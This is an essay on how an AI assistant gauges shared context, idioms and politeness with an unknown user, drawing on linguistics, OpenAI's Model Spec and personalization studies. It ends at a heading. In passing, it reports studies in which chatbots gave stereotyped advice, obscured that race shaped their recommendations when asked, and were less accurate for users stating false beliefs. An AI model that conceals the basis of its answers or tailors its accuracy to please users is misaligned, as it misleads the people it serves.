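# How an AI assistant should judge what it shares with a user it cannot see

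## What shared context is and how wording assumes it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, like any writer, depends on what its readers already know, including the language, the names of common things, and often the habits of one country. Linguists and psychologists call this shared knowledge common ground. The assistant usually knows almost nothing about the person typing, so the people who build it have to decide how much common ground its wording should assume. It can start by assuming that the user shares a lot or a little, infer the user's background, or ask about it.

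Suppose someone asks how long to roast a chicken. A familiar reply might run:

> Piece of cake! Crank the oven to 400 and give the bird an hour and a quarter. Don't spike the ball on the one-yard line, though. We all know that cousin whose chicken was still clucking, so wait until the thigh hits 165.

A plain reply to the same question:

> Roast a 1.5 kg (3.3 lb) chicken at 200 °C (400 °F) for about an hour and a quarter. It is ready when a thermometer in the thickest part of the thigh reads 74 °C (165 °F).

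An American who watches football and likes banter gets a quick, friendly answer from the familiar version. Someone who learned English at school in Hanoi may wonder why an answer about chicken mentions cake. American football players spike the ball, or slam it to the ground, after they score, so spiking it a yard short of the line means celebrating too soon. A cricket fan may not know this and may miss the hint that a chicken can look ready before it is. The clucking joke may annoy a reader whose last chicken made the family ill. "We all know" makes each of these problems slightly worse because it implies that everybody else understood. The temperature is given only as 400, with no unit. Home ovens marked in Celsius normally stop well below 400, so a reader with one has to work out that the figure is in Fahrenheit.

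Almost everyone can follow the facts in the plain reply, but it can still put people off. A nervous first-time cook with guests on the way gets no encouragement from it, and a user who opened with a joke may feel brushed aside. It also assumes that the reader owns a meat thermometer and can find the thigh. Every reply assumes something, so the disagreement is about what to assume and how much.

Markers of familiarity are wording that treats the user as an insider. Examples include "piece of cake", the football line, the joke and "we all know", as well as slang, informal address and unexplained references.

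### Common ground and how people build it

Common ground is what the people in a conversation know or assume and also take each other to know or assume. Two strangers on a train may both know the rules of American football, but the rules are not common ground between them because neither has any reason to think the other knows them.

The philosopher David Lewis made the idea precise in 1969 by asking what such mutual knowledge rests on. Call the basis *b*; it might be a spoken agreement to meet at noon. A proposition *p* (that both expect to meet at noon) is common ground for a group if:

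1. every member has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to every member that every member has information that *b* holds;
3. *b* indicates to every member that *p*.

This avoids an endless series of steps of the form "I know that you know that I know", which nobody could work through in the middle of a conversation. It also gives a way to test any marker of familiarity, which is to ask what *b* is. For two fans in a stadium, *b* is the fact that they are both sitting there. It is hard to name any basis for the football line between an assistant and a stranger with a chicken. Writing in English is a poor one, because most people who write English have never watched the game.

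The psychologist Herbert Clark divides common ground into two kinds. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same group, such as a nation, a profession or a generation. Two pediatricians who have never met can use the vocabulary of their profession as soon as they recognize each other as pediatricians. Personal common ground comes from what two parties have said or experienced together, and it has to be built up. Idioms and jokes draw mostly on the communal kind, so people can use them with strangers, but they go wrong when the stranger belongs to a different group.

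Observers rarely see common ground directly. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025) examines chat logs in which people help one another with Ubuntu, a free operating system. While a conversation runs smoothly, an outsider cannot tell what the two people took as shared. Their assumptions become visible when they misunderstand each other, as when a helper wrongly believes that the other person now knows how to write a certain command. Similarly, an assistant cannot tell that a user missed the football line if the user skips it without saying so.

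People in conversation check that they have been understood, which Clark calls grounding. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives an example from recorded speech, in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and says no only after he answers "yeah". On Clark and Brennan's analysis, he had not managed to ask his question until she showed that she had understood it. Every contribution therefore has a presentation phase, in which one person offers some words, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood them. The evidence can be a nod, an "uh huh", a fitting next remark or just continued attention. The two need only believe that the hearer has understood well enough for current purposes. Speakers who know too little about a hearer can put a questioning tone on a phrase they are unsure of,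 then pause for the hearer to confirm or correct it. Pairs who keep talking also develop shorthand for things they have already settled, as *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recounts from earlier experiments.

Speakers also plan what they say for particular hearers. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, call this audience design, and their main point is that hearers count on it. In one experiment they describe, a researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan beside his budget director, David Stockman. Asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", students named Reagan. Asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", they mostly named Stockman; only two of 20 thought the researcher meant Reagan. Both questions used the words "this man", and the students worked out which man he meant from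 how much he seemed to expect them to know. The experiment was small and limited to one campus, but the difference was large. By the same reasoning, someone who reads "don't spike the ball on the one-yard line" can infer that the writer expected the reader to understand it. A reader who doesn't understand it can infer that the writer had somebody else in mind.

### Politeness as closeness and as distance

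A missed idiom can be a problem of manners as well as understanding. In *Universals in language usage*, Brown and Levinson (1978) studied three unrelated languages and used "politeness" broadly enough to cover friendliness as well as formality. They argue that people want others to like and approve of them, and also to leave them free to act as they please. Positive politeness serves the first want by showing closeness, while negative politeness serves the second by avoiding imposition, through hedging, indirectness or formality.

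The book edition, *Politeness* (1996), lists eight of the strategies for positive politeness under the heading "Claim common ground". The wordings in the table are invented examples of how each might look in the chicken reply.

| Strategy | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Notice the hearer's interests, wants or needs | "Two hours until your guests arrive, so let's be quick." |
| Exaggerate interest, approval or sympathy | "What a fantastic dinner plan!" |
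| Intensify the hearer's interest | "Now comes the moment when the skin starts to crackle." |
| Use in-group markers: address forms, dialect, jargon, slang, clipped phrases | "Bung it in, mate." |
| Seek agreement | "Crisp skin, yes, crisp skin is the whole point." |
| Avoid disagreement | "Yes, you could microwave it, sort of, although..." |
| Presuppose, raise or assert common ground | "We all know that cousin." |
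| Joke | "Still clucking." |

The strategies share a heading but require very different things of the hearer. An assistant can notice that guests arrive in two hours for anyone who has mentioned it. In-group markers, presupposed knowledge and jokes depend on who the user is, and they cause the trouble in the chicken reply. An assistant can therefore be warm without being an insider, which is easy to forget when people treat "friendly" and "familiar" as the same thing. The football line does the opposite of what the heading "Don't presume/assume", under negative politeness, advises.

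Joking is on the list because jokes rest on background knowledge and values that both sides share, so a joke that works shows that they share them. Kotthoff (1996), in *Impoliteness and Conversational Joking*, agrees but objects that Brown and Levinson saw only half of it, since laughter can also shut people out. Her example is a circle of old friends in Vienna who tease their hostess for serving a cheap wine with the price sticker still on the bottle. The teasing isn't polite, but it works because the friendship is firm enough to do without politeness. To understand the teasing, a newcomer at the table would have needed to know both the brand of wine and the terms of the friendship. People seem to sense the danger of shutting others out. Bell, in *Managing Failed Humor in Interaction*, reports that both native and non-native speakers tended to avoid teasing in conversations across cultures.

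Brown and Levinson treat the social distance between two people, their relative power and the size of the imposition as already fixed when a conversation starts. They expect more positive politeness when the distance is smaller. Kotthoff objects that people also settle their distance through the talk itself, and much later research has moved toward her view, according to Penelope Brown's *Politeness and impoliteness* (2017). This is awkward for an assistant, which has no established distance to consult and whose opening words help to set one.

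In some languages the choice is part of the grammar. French has *tu* and *vous* for "you", and German has *du* and *Sie*. In *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity*, Roger Brown and Albert Gilman introduced the labels T for the familiar form and V for the polite one, from Latin *tu* and *vos*. For centuries the choice depended on power, so a master said T to a servant and received V. Later it came to depend on solidarity, by which Brown and Gilman mean a similar outlook that comes from family, profession, a common task or the like. Two people now normally use the same form with each other. Several French informants said that mountaineers switch to a mutual *tu* above a certain altitude, which Brown and Gilman liked to think was the point where the climbers' lives hang by a single thread.

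An assistant can hardly write German for long without choosing between *du* and *Sie*. Bitkom's *Duzen oder siezen, loben oder schimpfen?* (2024), a survey by the German digital industry association, found that 99 percent of people who had used an AI chatbot said *du* to it. That figure alone does not show whether users mean the *du* they use with friends, which would be a reason for the chatbot to say *du* back, or the *du* they would use for a tool. Speakers have also used the familiar form for servants and, in medieval French, for animals, without expecting it in return.

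### Fitting the content and claiming membership

Suppose the person with the chicken mentions living in Manchester. The assistant can now give the oven temperature in Celsius and drop the Fahrenheit. It can also write "Bung it in, mate." Both changes use the same fact about the user, but the first fits the content to the user's needs, while in the second the assistant speaks as though it belonged to the user's group.

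A pharmacist in Seville who explains a dose to an English tourist in English, in units the tourist knows, is adapting the content to the listener. Nobody thinks the pharmacist is pretending to be from England. A pharmacist who also tried a Cockney accent would be claiming to belong to the tourist's group, without making the dose any clearer.

A rough test is whether the user would lose anything needed for the task if the wording were removed. Leaving out the temperature unit could spoil the chicken, but leaving out "mate" would not affect it. The two also differ in how a wrong assumption can be corrected. If the Manchester user turns out to have an American oven, the assistant can give the temperature in Fahrenheit. If the user has just moved there from Lagos and finds "mate" presumptuous, the assistant can't fix the mistake with a new figure, because it has already shown what it assumed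 about who the user is.

It is not always clear whether wording claims membership in a group. Brown and Levinson put jargon and slang under one strategy, but a cardiologist who asks about myocardial infarction is best served by an answer in the same terms, because they are exact. Adding "We see this on the ward all the time" would claim membership. Dialect is harder to judge. If a user writes in Singapore English, a reply in the same variety might count as answering in the user's language or as putting on an accent, and the strike-out test does not settle which.

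Wording that assumes the user is familiar with a subject often appears with wording that claims membership in a group, but the two are different. With the football line, the assistant treats the user as someone who knows the game. By writing "we all know", it also counts itself among the people who do.

### Where the assistant stands

Human speakers misjudge strangers too, but they have more to go on. A cook at a market stall can hear a customer's accent and see the frown at "one-yard line". Clark and Brennan describe media by what they allow, and face-to-face talk allows people to see and hear each other in a shared physical setting. Live conversation by keyboard allows none of this, though it keeps the turns in order and lets people reread what the other side wrote. Text chat with an assistant is much like that, so a puzzled user has to say so in writing or let it pass. Brennan observes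 in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people writing emails and letters also tend to write more at a time before checking that they have been understood. A long reply may contain half a dozen idioms before the user can react to one.

The first message gives few cues. Clark and Murphy say people judge what they share from membership in a community, having been in the same place, and having taken part in the same conversation. When a chat opens with a question about roasting chicken, the user's communities are mostly unknown, there is no common place, and the conversation is one message long. The conversation grows from there, and some assistants now keep notes between sessions, which could carry personal common ground forward. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) questions whether what two parties have settled survives once a system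 has compressed it into stored memory and retrieved it later.

Guessing what context is shared is riskier for a widely used assistant than for a human speaker. A person picks up habits in a few communities and mostly talks to people from them, while the assistant brings one set of trained habits to a worldwide public. Germany, for example, ranked among the top three countries for paid ChatGPT subscriptions in figures OpenAI released in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Here's how Germans use ChatGPT according to OpenAI* (2025). Broadcasters have long addressed a mixed audience they cannot see, but unlike them, the assistant can stop to check whether a user followed, because it talks to each user in a separate conversation.

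An assistant also has no group of its own, since it didn't grow up anywhere and has never practiced a trade. It may belong to the community of English speakers because it uses the language, but that supplies very little of what an in-joke needs. In Clark and Murphy's example, two Parisians can take for granted whatever all Parisians know once each recognizes the other as a Parisian. An assistant may know more about Paris than either of them, but it can never take part in that recognition. Its use of "we all know" doesn't help a reader who isn't part of the "we", even if users treat the assistant as a kind of character, like the narrator of a novel, and so aren't deceived by the phrase.

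A language's grammar can force the assistant to place itself in a group. In Polish, a woman says "I did it" as *zrobiłam* and a man says *zrobiłem*. A language model has no body or life story to determine which form is right, as *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) points out, but it still has to choose one from context.

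## Two views of the starting point: familiarity or distance

OpenAI has argued for both a familiar and a distant way of opening a conversation. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a public description of how its models should behave, says under "Be suitably professional" that the assistant should by default sound like a colleague, not a close friend, and should not assume "familiarity or closeness". Under "Be warm", OpenAI asks for humor, playfulness and gentle wit from an assistant that doesn't take itself too seriously ("it's a matrix of numbers, after all!").

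OpenAI has since replaced this version, but the two passages still state the two views well. The views are compatible for most of a conversation, since colleagues can be funny. They conflict at the first message, when the assistant has to guess who is reading in order to make a joke.

### The case for starting familiar

People who ask for help are often a little embarrassed about needing it. A light reply reassures a nervous cook that the question wasn't stupid, and a cook who feels at ease is more likely to ask another. OpenAI considered this important enough to mark accurate answers as faulty when their tone was flat. In one example, a user who has "no clue" how encryption works asks how two apps agree on a secret key. OpenAI rejects a correct explanation as dry and approves one that begins "That's the clever part!" In another, a new birdwatcher gets sound advice about warblers and goldfinches,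 which OpenAI faults as transactional.

Many users seem to want some familiarity from a chatbot. In *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024) gave 327 information workers sliders for a chatbot's formality, empathy, sociability, humor and personification (how much it seems like a person), which they tried in seven kinds of use. For most traits, the average preference peaked around the middle of the scale. Participants valued formality most in customer service and coding, and favored empathy and sociability more in wellbeing and gaming.

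Average slider settings near the middle are decent evidence against a chatbot with no warmth, but weaker evidence for opening with an in-joke. Such an average can come from people who agree on the middle or from people split between the two extremes. None of the sliders covered idioms or cultural references, and the participants set the tone for themselves, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger would understand.

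Plain wording also has a social meaning. In an office where everyone is on first-name terms, careful formal prose comes from the legal department or from a manager with bad news. Formality can also signal rank, as it once did when servants addressed their masters as *vous*. A user who writes "yooooooooo" and receives "Hello! How can I assist you today?" may feel kept at a distance, like a customer, and OpenAI marks that reply as overly formal.

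References can also be useful. An American who understands the football line in the chicken recipe gets a vivid warning in a few words, plus the small pleasure of recognition. If an assistant removes every phrase that some reader might not understand, the readers who would have enjoyed those phrases lose them and gain nothing.

However, most of these arguments support warmth, which an assistant can show without being an insider. For a user who dreads Monday, OpenAI's approved answer suggests a good coffee or a playlist for the commute. OpenAI rejects an alternative that opens with "The Sunday scaries", slang for the same dread, but its stated objection is to hyperbole, not to a phrase some readers won't know. The pleasure of recognition and the brevity of a shared phrase do support insider wording in particular. These benefits are real, but smaller than those the case seems to offer at first.

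### The case for starting distant

The main argument for distance is that wrongly assuming familiarity can do more harm than wrongly assuming distance. A football fan who gets the plain warning still understands it and misses only a joke, whereas an outsider who gets only the football line may serve undercooked chicken.

Users can also invite closeness more easily than they can refuse it. In OpenAI's examples, "Yo! What's up?" is the wrong answer to "Hello." but the right answer to "yooooooooo", so a user can invite a casual reply with one word. Refusing closeness takes more effort because the user has to tell a friendly assistant to be less friendly. Similarly, German speakers have a customary way to offer each other the informal *du*, but going back to the formal *Sie* usually means that something has gone wrong between them.

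One objection to starting distant is that users can ask the assistant to stop joking without offending it, but users who didn't recognize a joke won't know what to ask it to stop doing. A better objection is that users who would love some banter may never find out that it is available, since a plain reply gives no sign of it. A warm tone reduces this drawback but doesn't remove it.

Users may also share an assistant's replies, and OpenAI wants those replies to be polite enough to show to a coworker, teacher or doctor. The person who asked about the chicken may forward the answer to a mother-in-law in another country, so even a correct guess about the user can be wrong for the next reader. A writer who doesn't know who will read a text has a reason to keep it plain.

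An assistant can keep its distance without stiff formality. OpenAI adds that a professional tone should be courteous, comprehensible and "not overly casual", but not stuffy or full of business jargon. The complaints about coldness and rank are about stiff formality, so they apply much less to a friendly, plain reply that mentions the guests and wishes the cook luck. Once each side gives up the worst version of its view, they still disagree about whether a warm reply should contain references that the user may not share.

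### What developers have written down

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), published before the reorganization, describes defaults, including tone, as the assistant's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. A user can shift tone or style just by writing differently. Truthfulness and objectivity change only on an explicit instruction, and OpenAI didn't want them to "quietly drift based on vibes". OpenAI also observed that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". A default that is easy to change suits an assistant in that position, as long as the user's writing shows that the guess was wrong.

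In one example in the 2025 spec, a user who has said they are based in the United States asks "Don't all lives matter?" OpenAI approves a yes with a note that people who rejected the premise of the Black Lives Matter movement have used the phrase. When a user asks in Korean whether all lives matter, the approved answer is a plain yes. OpenAI comments that without such context there "shouldn't be a disclaimer". The assistant therefore shouldn't assume that everyone is taking part in an American argument. One drawback is that a Korean speaker in Los Angeles who hasn't mentioned living there gets no note.

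OpenAI addressed claims of membership less directly. It told the assistant not to pretend to be human or to have feelings, and rejected a reply in which the assistant says it is sad too because cosmic rays have been flipping its bits. "We all know that cousin" fits this rule poorly, because an assistant has no cousins. But OpenAI also approved "I'm chugging along as always", so it allowed figures of speech that nobody takes literally.

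On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the spec around five values and removed most of the detailed style guidance. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the values as a way to help models judge situations that their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. This is sensible in the middle of a conversation, but it doesn't settle how to begin one, because a new user with no stored history hasn't yet shown any preference. The new default of following relevant social norms leaves a similar gap, since norms about joking with strangers differ between countries and the assistant has to know which ones are relevant.

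The new spec has more detail on how a model should use what it knows about someone. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the model shouldn't use information merely because it is available, and should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. It also shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference. If a user once asked for a birthday poem in Manchester slang, for instance, the model shouldn't write "mate" from then on. When something is unclear, sensitive or high-stakes, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads the same guidance to mean that the model should work in what it knows silently or naturally when it can.

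Those two readings are compatible, but they don't deal well with idioms. A single idiom is almost never sensitive or likely to cause a serious mistake, so an assistant could follow this guidance and presume the same wrong background in every reply without ever having to mention it. Neither Cornelißen nor Newsroom America reports a specific rule about idioms or about a user's country.

Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed "kindness", "love humanity" and "be curious", and denies that these were ever matters of style. He contrasts the spec, which he sees as principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. This difference may matter less than it seems for the chicken recipe, because good character gives an assistant a reason to care whether a joke leaves someone out but doesn't help it estimate how likely this user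 is to get the joke.

Written guidance is only a target, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the spec. The company also changes tone by updating the models. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), on the day of the reorganization OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people using ChatGPT free, on the Go plan or without signing in. This update reduces exaggerated approval, which is one kind of positive politeness, but does not address shared references.

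### A worked example

The invented numbers below illustrate the choice between a plain warning, a bare reference, and a reference with a gloss (a few added words that explain it).

| Wording | Example | User shares the reference | User does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "The chicken can look ready before it is." | 0 | 0 |
| Glossed | "Don't spike the ball on the one-yard line, meaning don't celebrate too early." | +0.6 | −0.5 |
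| Bare | "Don't spike the ball on the one-yard line." | +1 | −4 |

Plain wording is the baseline for comparison. An unexplained sports reference pleases a fan, but an outsider is briefly confused and misses the warning. Explaining the reference makes the meaning clear, but it dulls the joke for people who already knew it and makes everyone else read about a sport they don't follow. The explained version therefore has both a smaller benefit and a smaller downside. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 spec, the assistant is asked for a witty name for a podcast about property in Las Vegas. It suggests "Leaving Las Vegas?" and adds that this plays on the title of a 1995 film.

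Let *p* be the chance that the user shares the reference. The average payoffs are then:

- plain: 0
- glossed: 0.6*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1.1*p* − 0.5
- bare: *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

Plain wording is best when *p* is below about 0.45. Above that, 1.1*p* is more than 0.5, so the gloss is better. The bare reference is best when *p* is above about 0.90, where 5*p* − 4 is more than 1.1*p* − 0.5. The bare reference also beats plain wording when *p* is between 0.80 and 0.90, but the gloss is better than both in that range.

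Suppose 20 in every 100 users know the football phrase. The bare version gains 20 points from those users and loses 320 from the other 80, a net loss of 300. The version with a gloss loses 28 points overall, and plain wording loses none.

The limits depend on the payoffs. Suppose a bare reference gains *a* or loses *b*, and a glossed one gains *g* or loses *h*. The gloss becomes better than plain wording at *h* / (*g* + *h*), and the bare reference becomes better than the gloss at (*b* − *h*) / (*a* − *g* + *b* − *h*). If the first limit is higher than the second, the gloss is never the best choice, and the bare reference becomes better than plain wording at *b* / (*a* + *b*).

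| Change to the payoffs | Plain is best | Gloss is best | Bare is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| Missing a bare reference costs 1, as in small talk | below 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.56 | above 0.56 |
| Missing it costs 20, as with a medicine dose | below 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.98 | above 0.98 |
| Explaining spoils the joke, so a shared gloss earns only 0.1 | below 0.80 | never | above 0.80 |
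| Plain wording seems cold and scores −0.3 | below 0.18 | 0.18 to 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| Shared references earn three times as much (3 bare, 1.8 glossed), and missing a bare one costs 1 | below 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.29 | above 0.29 |

The row about coldness is the most surprising. If plain wording puts people off, the lower limit falls a long way, but the upper limit doesn't change. The complaint that plain wording is cold therefore supports using more explained references, but not unexplained ones.

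Someone who favors a familiar start could accept this arithmetic and choose the last row, where a bare reference is worth using even if only three users in ten will get it. Someone who favors distance would say that the gain in that row is too high and the penalty for a miss too low. Experiments on how users react can narrow this disagreement about payoffs.

The two sides also disagree about *p*. People who picture the user as much like themselves will put it near 1, while people who picture a worldwide public will put it far lower. Testing who knows a given phrase can help here too. The results will probably vary by phrase, since many learners of English meet "piece of cake" in class and few meet the one-yard line. An assistant could then open with the first phrase and leave out the second, a choice that neither view recommends as a general rule.

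Even with better numbers, a developer would still have to choose how much weight to give users who repeatedly miss references. At *p* = 0.95, the bare reference is clearly better on average, since 95 users in 100 gain 1 point each and five lose 4 each. But the same people tend to miss references from one culture. If the same five users miss the reference in each of twenty replies, each of them loses 80 points while everyone else gains 20. The average still favors the bare reference, but a developer who finds that unfair will want a limit higher than 0.90.

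## Two views of adjustment: match the inferred user or establish common ground by asking

An assistant that always opens in the same manner, whether familiar or distant, treats all new users alike, even when a first message hints at who wrote it. Someone who asks about roasting a chicken from Tesco, a British supermarket chain, probably lives in Britain. The assistant could guess the user's background from this and write to match, or it could ask.

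### The case for matching

People often adapt to their listeners without asking them anything first. A doctor, for example, describes a fracture differently to a colleague than to the patient. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, hold language models to the same standard. They borrow the term "pragmatic speaker" from a theory in which speakers choose the words that will tell a particular listener the most. Such a speaker gives an oven temperature in Celsius to a French user and in Fahrenheit to an American, without either having to say where they live.

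Using one manner for everyone also favors some users over others. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven chatbots about 120,000 invented requests for American universities or neighborhoods, then checked the recommendations against government statistics on race. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race. Other users had to say more about themselves before the chatbots suggested places with more people of their race. This measure of good advice is debatable, since a Black student may not care how many other Black students a university has. Still, the results suggest that an assistant that declines to guess falls back on a default that fits some people better than others.

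The argument is strongest for the content of a reply. Miao and colleagues studied units of measurement because they considered them relatively safe to personalize. They reasoned that a country standardizes its units, so there is a right answer. Even so, they left Britain out of their questions about distance and room size because it mixes metric and imperial units. Forms of address have no such standard to indicate, for example, whether someone in Manchester likes being called "mate".

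### Implicit personalization and when it is acceptable

In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) define implicit personalization as inferring a user's background from the way they wrote, then tailoring the answer to it. Their example is the question "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests an American, so the answer is brown. With "colour", the user is more likely to mean a soccer ball, so the answer is black and white. They also give a general answer that mentions both balls, which is one clause longer but doesn't require a guess.

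The ideal test of whether a model personalizes its answers would change only its inference about the user. Nobody can reliably do that inside a large model, so Jin and colleagues change the wording of the question instead. They write the same question twice, with "color" and "metro" in one version and "colour" and "tube" in the other, and compare the replies. All seven models they tested, GPT-4 and six older or smaller ones, gave different answers to the two versions.

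Whether this is acceptable depends on the use, and Jin and colleagues propose three tests drawn from three schools of moral philosophy:

1. Does the tailored reply do more good than the untailored one, counting other people and later effects as well as the user's immediate satisfaction? (consequentialism)
2. Does using this background for this purpose break a law or regulation, for instance on privacy or discrimination? (deontology)
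3. Would people accept the practice after discussing it, and do users know about it and consent? (contractualism)

They regard the football answer as a good use. A bad use would be to write a worse essay for a student whose request is in African American English or contains a learner's mistakes. Jin and colleagues report such a gap in only one model, Alpaca, but their p-values for five of the other six also fall below the threshold they set. Their mixed case is a user who states a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and then asks about something else, such as whether vaccines cause autism. GPT-4 was about seven percentage points less accurate for these users. The case is mixed because the answer may please the user but leaves the public worse off.

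Giving Celsius to the cook in Manchester passes the first test easily and probably the second. Saying "mate" may fail the first, since it adds nothing to the recipe. The third is hard for any silent guess to pass, because users can't consent to an inference they don't know about. Asking the assistant afterwards may not reveal the inference. When Kantharuban and colleagues asked the chatbots whether race had influenced their recommendations, the answers obscured the fact that it had.

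A single cue is also weak evidence. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some people in America use British English, and that people from other countries use both British and American English. A Canadian who writes "colour" may well be picturing a brown football, and an Australian in Melbourne may well be picturing a red one.

### Weighing several backgrounds at once

An assistant that matches doesn't have to settle on one background. Miao and colleagues express the ideal as a formula:

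> P(*y* | *X*) = the sum over *B* of P(*y* | *X*, *B*) × P(*B* | *X*)

Here *X* is the conversation so far, *B* is a possible background, and *y* is a possible answer. For each background, the assistant works out how suitable the answer would be for a user with that background, then multiplies this by the probability, given the conversation, that the user has it. It adds up the products, so a background that is only 10 percent likely still gets a weight of one tenth.

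Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the cook is American. The invented figures below show how likely each form of answer would be if the assistant knew the cook's background, and the last column applies the formula.

| Oven temperature given in | If the user is American | If the user is not | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahrenheit only | 0.55 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Celsius only | 0 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
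| Both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Giving the temperature in both units is the best choice overall, even though it is only second best for Americans and for everyone else. An assistant that went by the likelier background would give only Fahrenheit, and 40 percent of such users would have to convert it.

The formula leaves out how serious a mistake would be, so it can't determine on its own whether a 40 percent risk is tolerable. Using the wrong unit, for example, matters more than telling a joke that falls flat. The formula also assumes that each user has exactly one background. Someone who grew up in Lagos and has lived in Manchester for twenty years may be both Nigerian and British, rather than having an even chance of being one or the other. Miao and colleagues themselves warn that personalizing too much can ignore people with two cultures and perpetuate stereotypes.

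### The case for asking

The simplest argument for asking is that the user knows the answer. Clues about nationality, however many there are, only make one answer more likely, because Tesco also has supermarkets in Budapest and people in Manchester sometimes own imported ovens. The assistant can find out with one short question, such as "Is your oven marked in Celsius or Fahrenheit?"

A guess can also turn into a stereotype. In some of Kantharuban and colleagues' requests for university recommendations, the invented students had similar grades and the same worries about cost, and differed only in dialect. The chatbots' explanations emphasized lenient admissions more for Hispanic students and part-time work more for Black students. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) objects to implicit personalization more generally because it reduces people to "feature vectors", or lists of traits.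 It also points to research in which models relied on stereotypes when a situation was ambiguous, which is when an assistant would need to guess.

Supporters of matching can reply that careful weighting limits the damage, since a guess held at 60 percent shouldn't produce a confident stereotype, but this works only if the assistant drops the guess when better evidence arrives. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025), simulated users stated their gender and then chatted about stereotyped food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. In one example, a user says he is a man and asks about clothing design, and the model infers that he is a woman. All three models tested made assumptions of this kind about gender. This is evidence against guessing, but it is also a problem for asking, because an answer is useful only if the model keeps using it. Neplenbroek and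 colleagues largely corrected the error by steering the model's internal representation back towards what the user had said.

The third argument is that a silent guess creates no common ground. If an assistant infers from "colour" that the user is British, the user doesn't know it has done so, and the two have no shared basis in Lewis's sense even if the guess is correct. A question and its answer stay in the conversation, where both sides can refer to them. If the answer was wrong or the assistant misread it, the user can see what to correct.

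### What a question costs

The usual objection to asking is that constant questions irritate people. Someone who wants to know how long to roast a chicken would look it up elsewhere if they first had to give their nationality, favorite sport and sense of humor.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this objection into a rule. An assistant should ask only when this quantity is above zero:

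> net value of a question = expected payoff of the best reply after the answer − expected payoff of the best reply now − cost of the question to the user

A question has no value if its answer wouldn't change the reply. Higher stakes justify more questions. Dong and colleagues valued a correct medical diagnosis ten times as highly as a correct guess in an animal guessing game, and their method kept asking questions for longer in the medical case. Asking a fixed number of questions did poorly because each extra question helped at first but eventually did more harm than good. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this reasoning to decision theory of the 1950s and 1960s, and cites research showing that the harm from an interruption also depends on when it comes.

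The rule is sound, but a model has to estimate every term in it. Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But when *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for simulated customer service, it didn't reduce the burden on users.

Zhang and colleagues also examined what makes questions tiring. They give each question one point, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. A question is worth asking if the answer is missing from the conversation, the assistant can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations that contained equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75 percent of the time. The length of the questions was almost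 no help in predicting which conversation they would find more tiring, while whether the questions were worth asking predicted it nearly as well as the full score did.

By this standard, "Do you follow American football?" is a poor question because the user doesn't need to follow football to roast a chicken. The question about the oven is better, although the assistant can avoid asking it by giving both temperatures.

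Limiting the number of questions reduces the burden but also lowers the models' reward. With one to three questions per task, the models kept 86 to 94 percent of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. But they could earn much of that reward without asking anything, and they kept only 49 to 80 percent of the extra reward that came from asking.

Real people seem to tolerate a few relevant questions well. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Those participants felt better understood and more satisfied, and only 17 percent agreed that answering took extra effort.

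Participants who had answered the questions were less likely to correct faulty responses. They accepted 52 percent of them unchanged, against 39 percent for the other participants, and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, against 81 seconds. In one faulty response, a user who wants to install the lock personally gets a suitable lock, but it takes two weeks to arrive and the deadline is one week. Participants were more likely to accept a response if its error concerned something the assistant had asked about. The responses also followed the preferences that people had just stated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a better-fitting response. Either way, a question that establishes common ground on one point can lead the user to assume that the assistant has understood the rest.

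An assistant trying to reduce its uncertainty may also draw out sensitive information with its questions, as Dong and colleagues note. This is a reason to ask about the user's oven rather than their nationality. The oven question reveals less about the user, and its answer is more useful because a country is only a clue to what is printed on the dial.

### Cheaper moves

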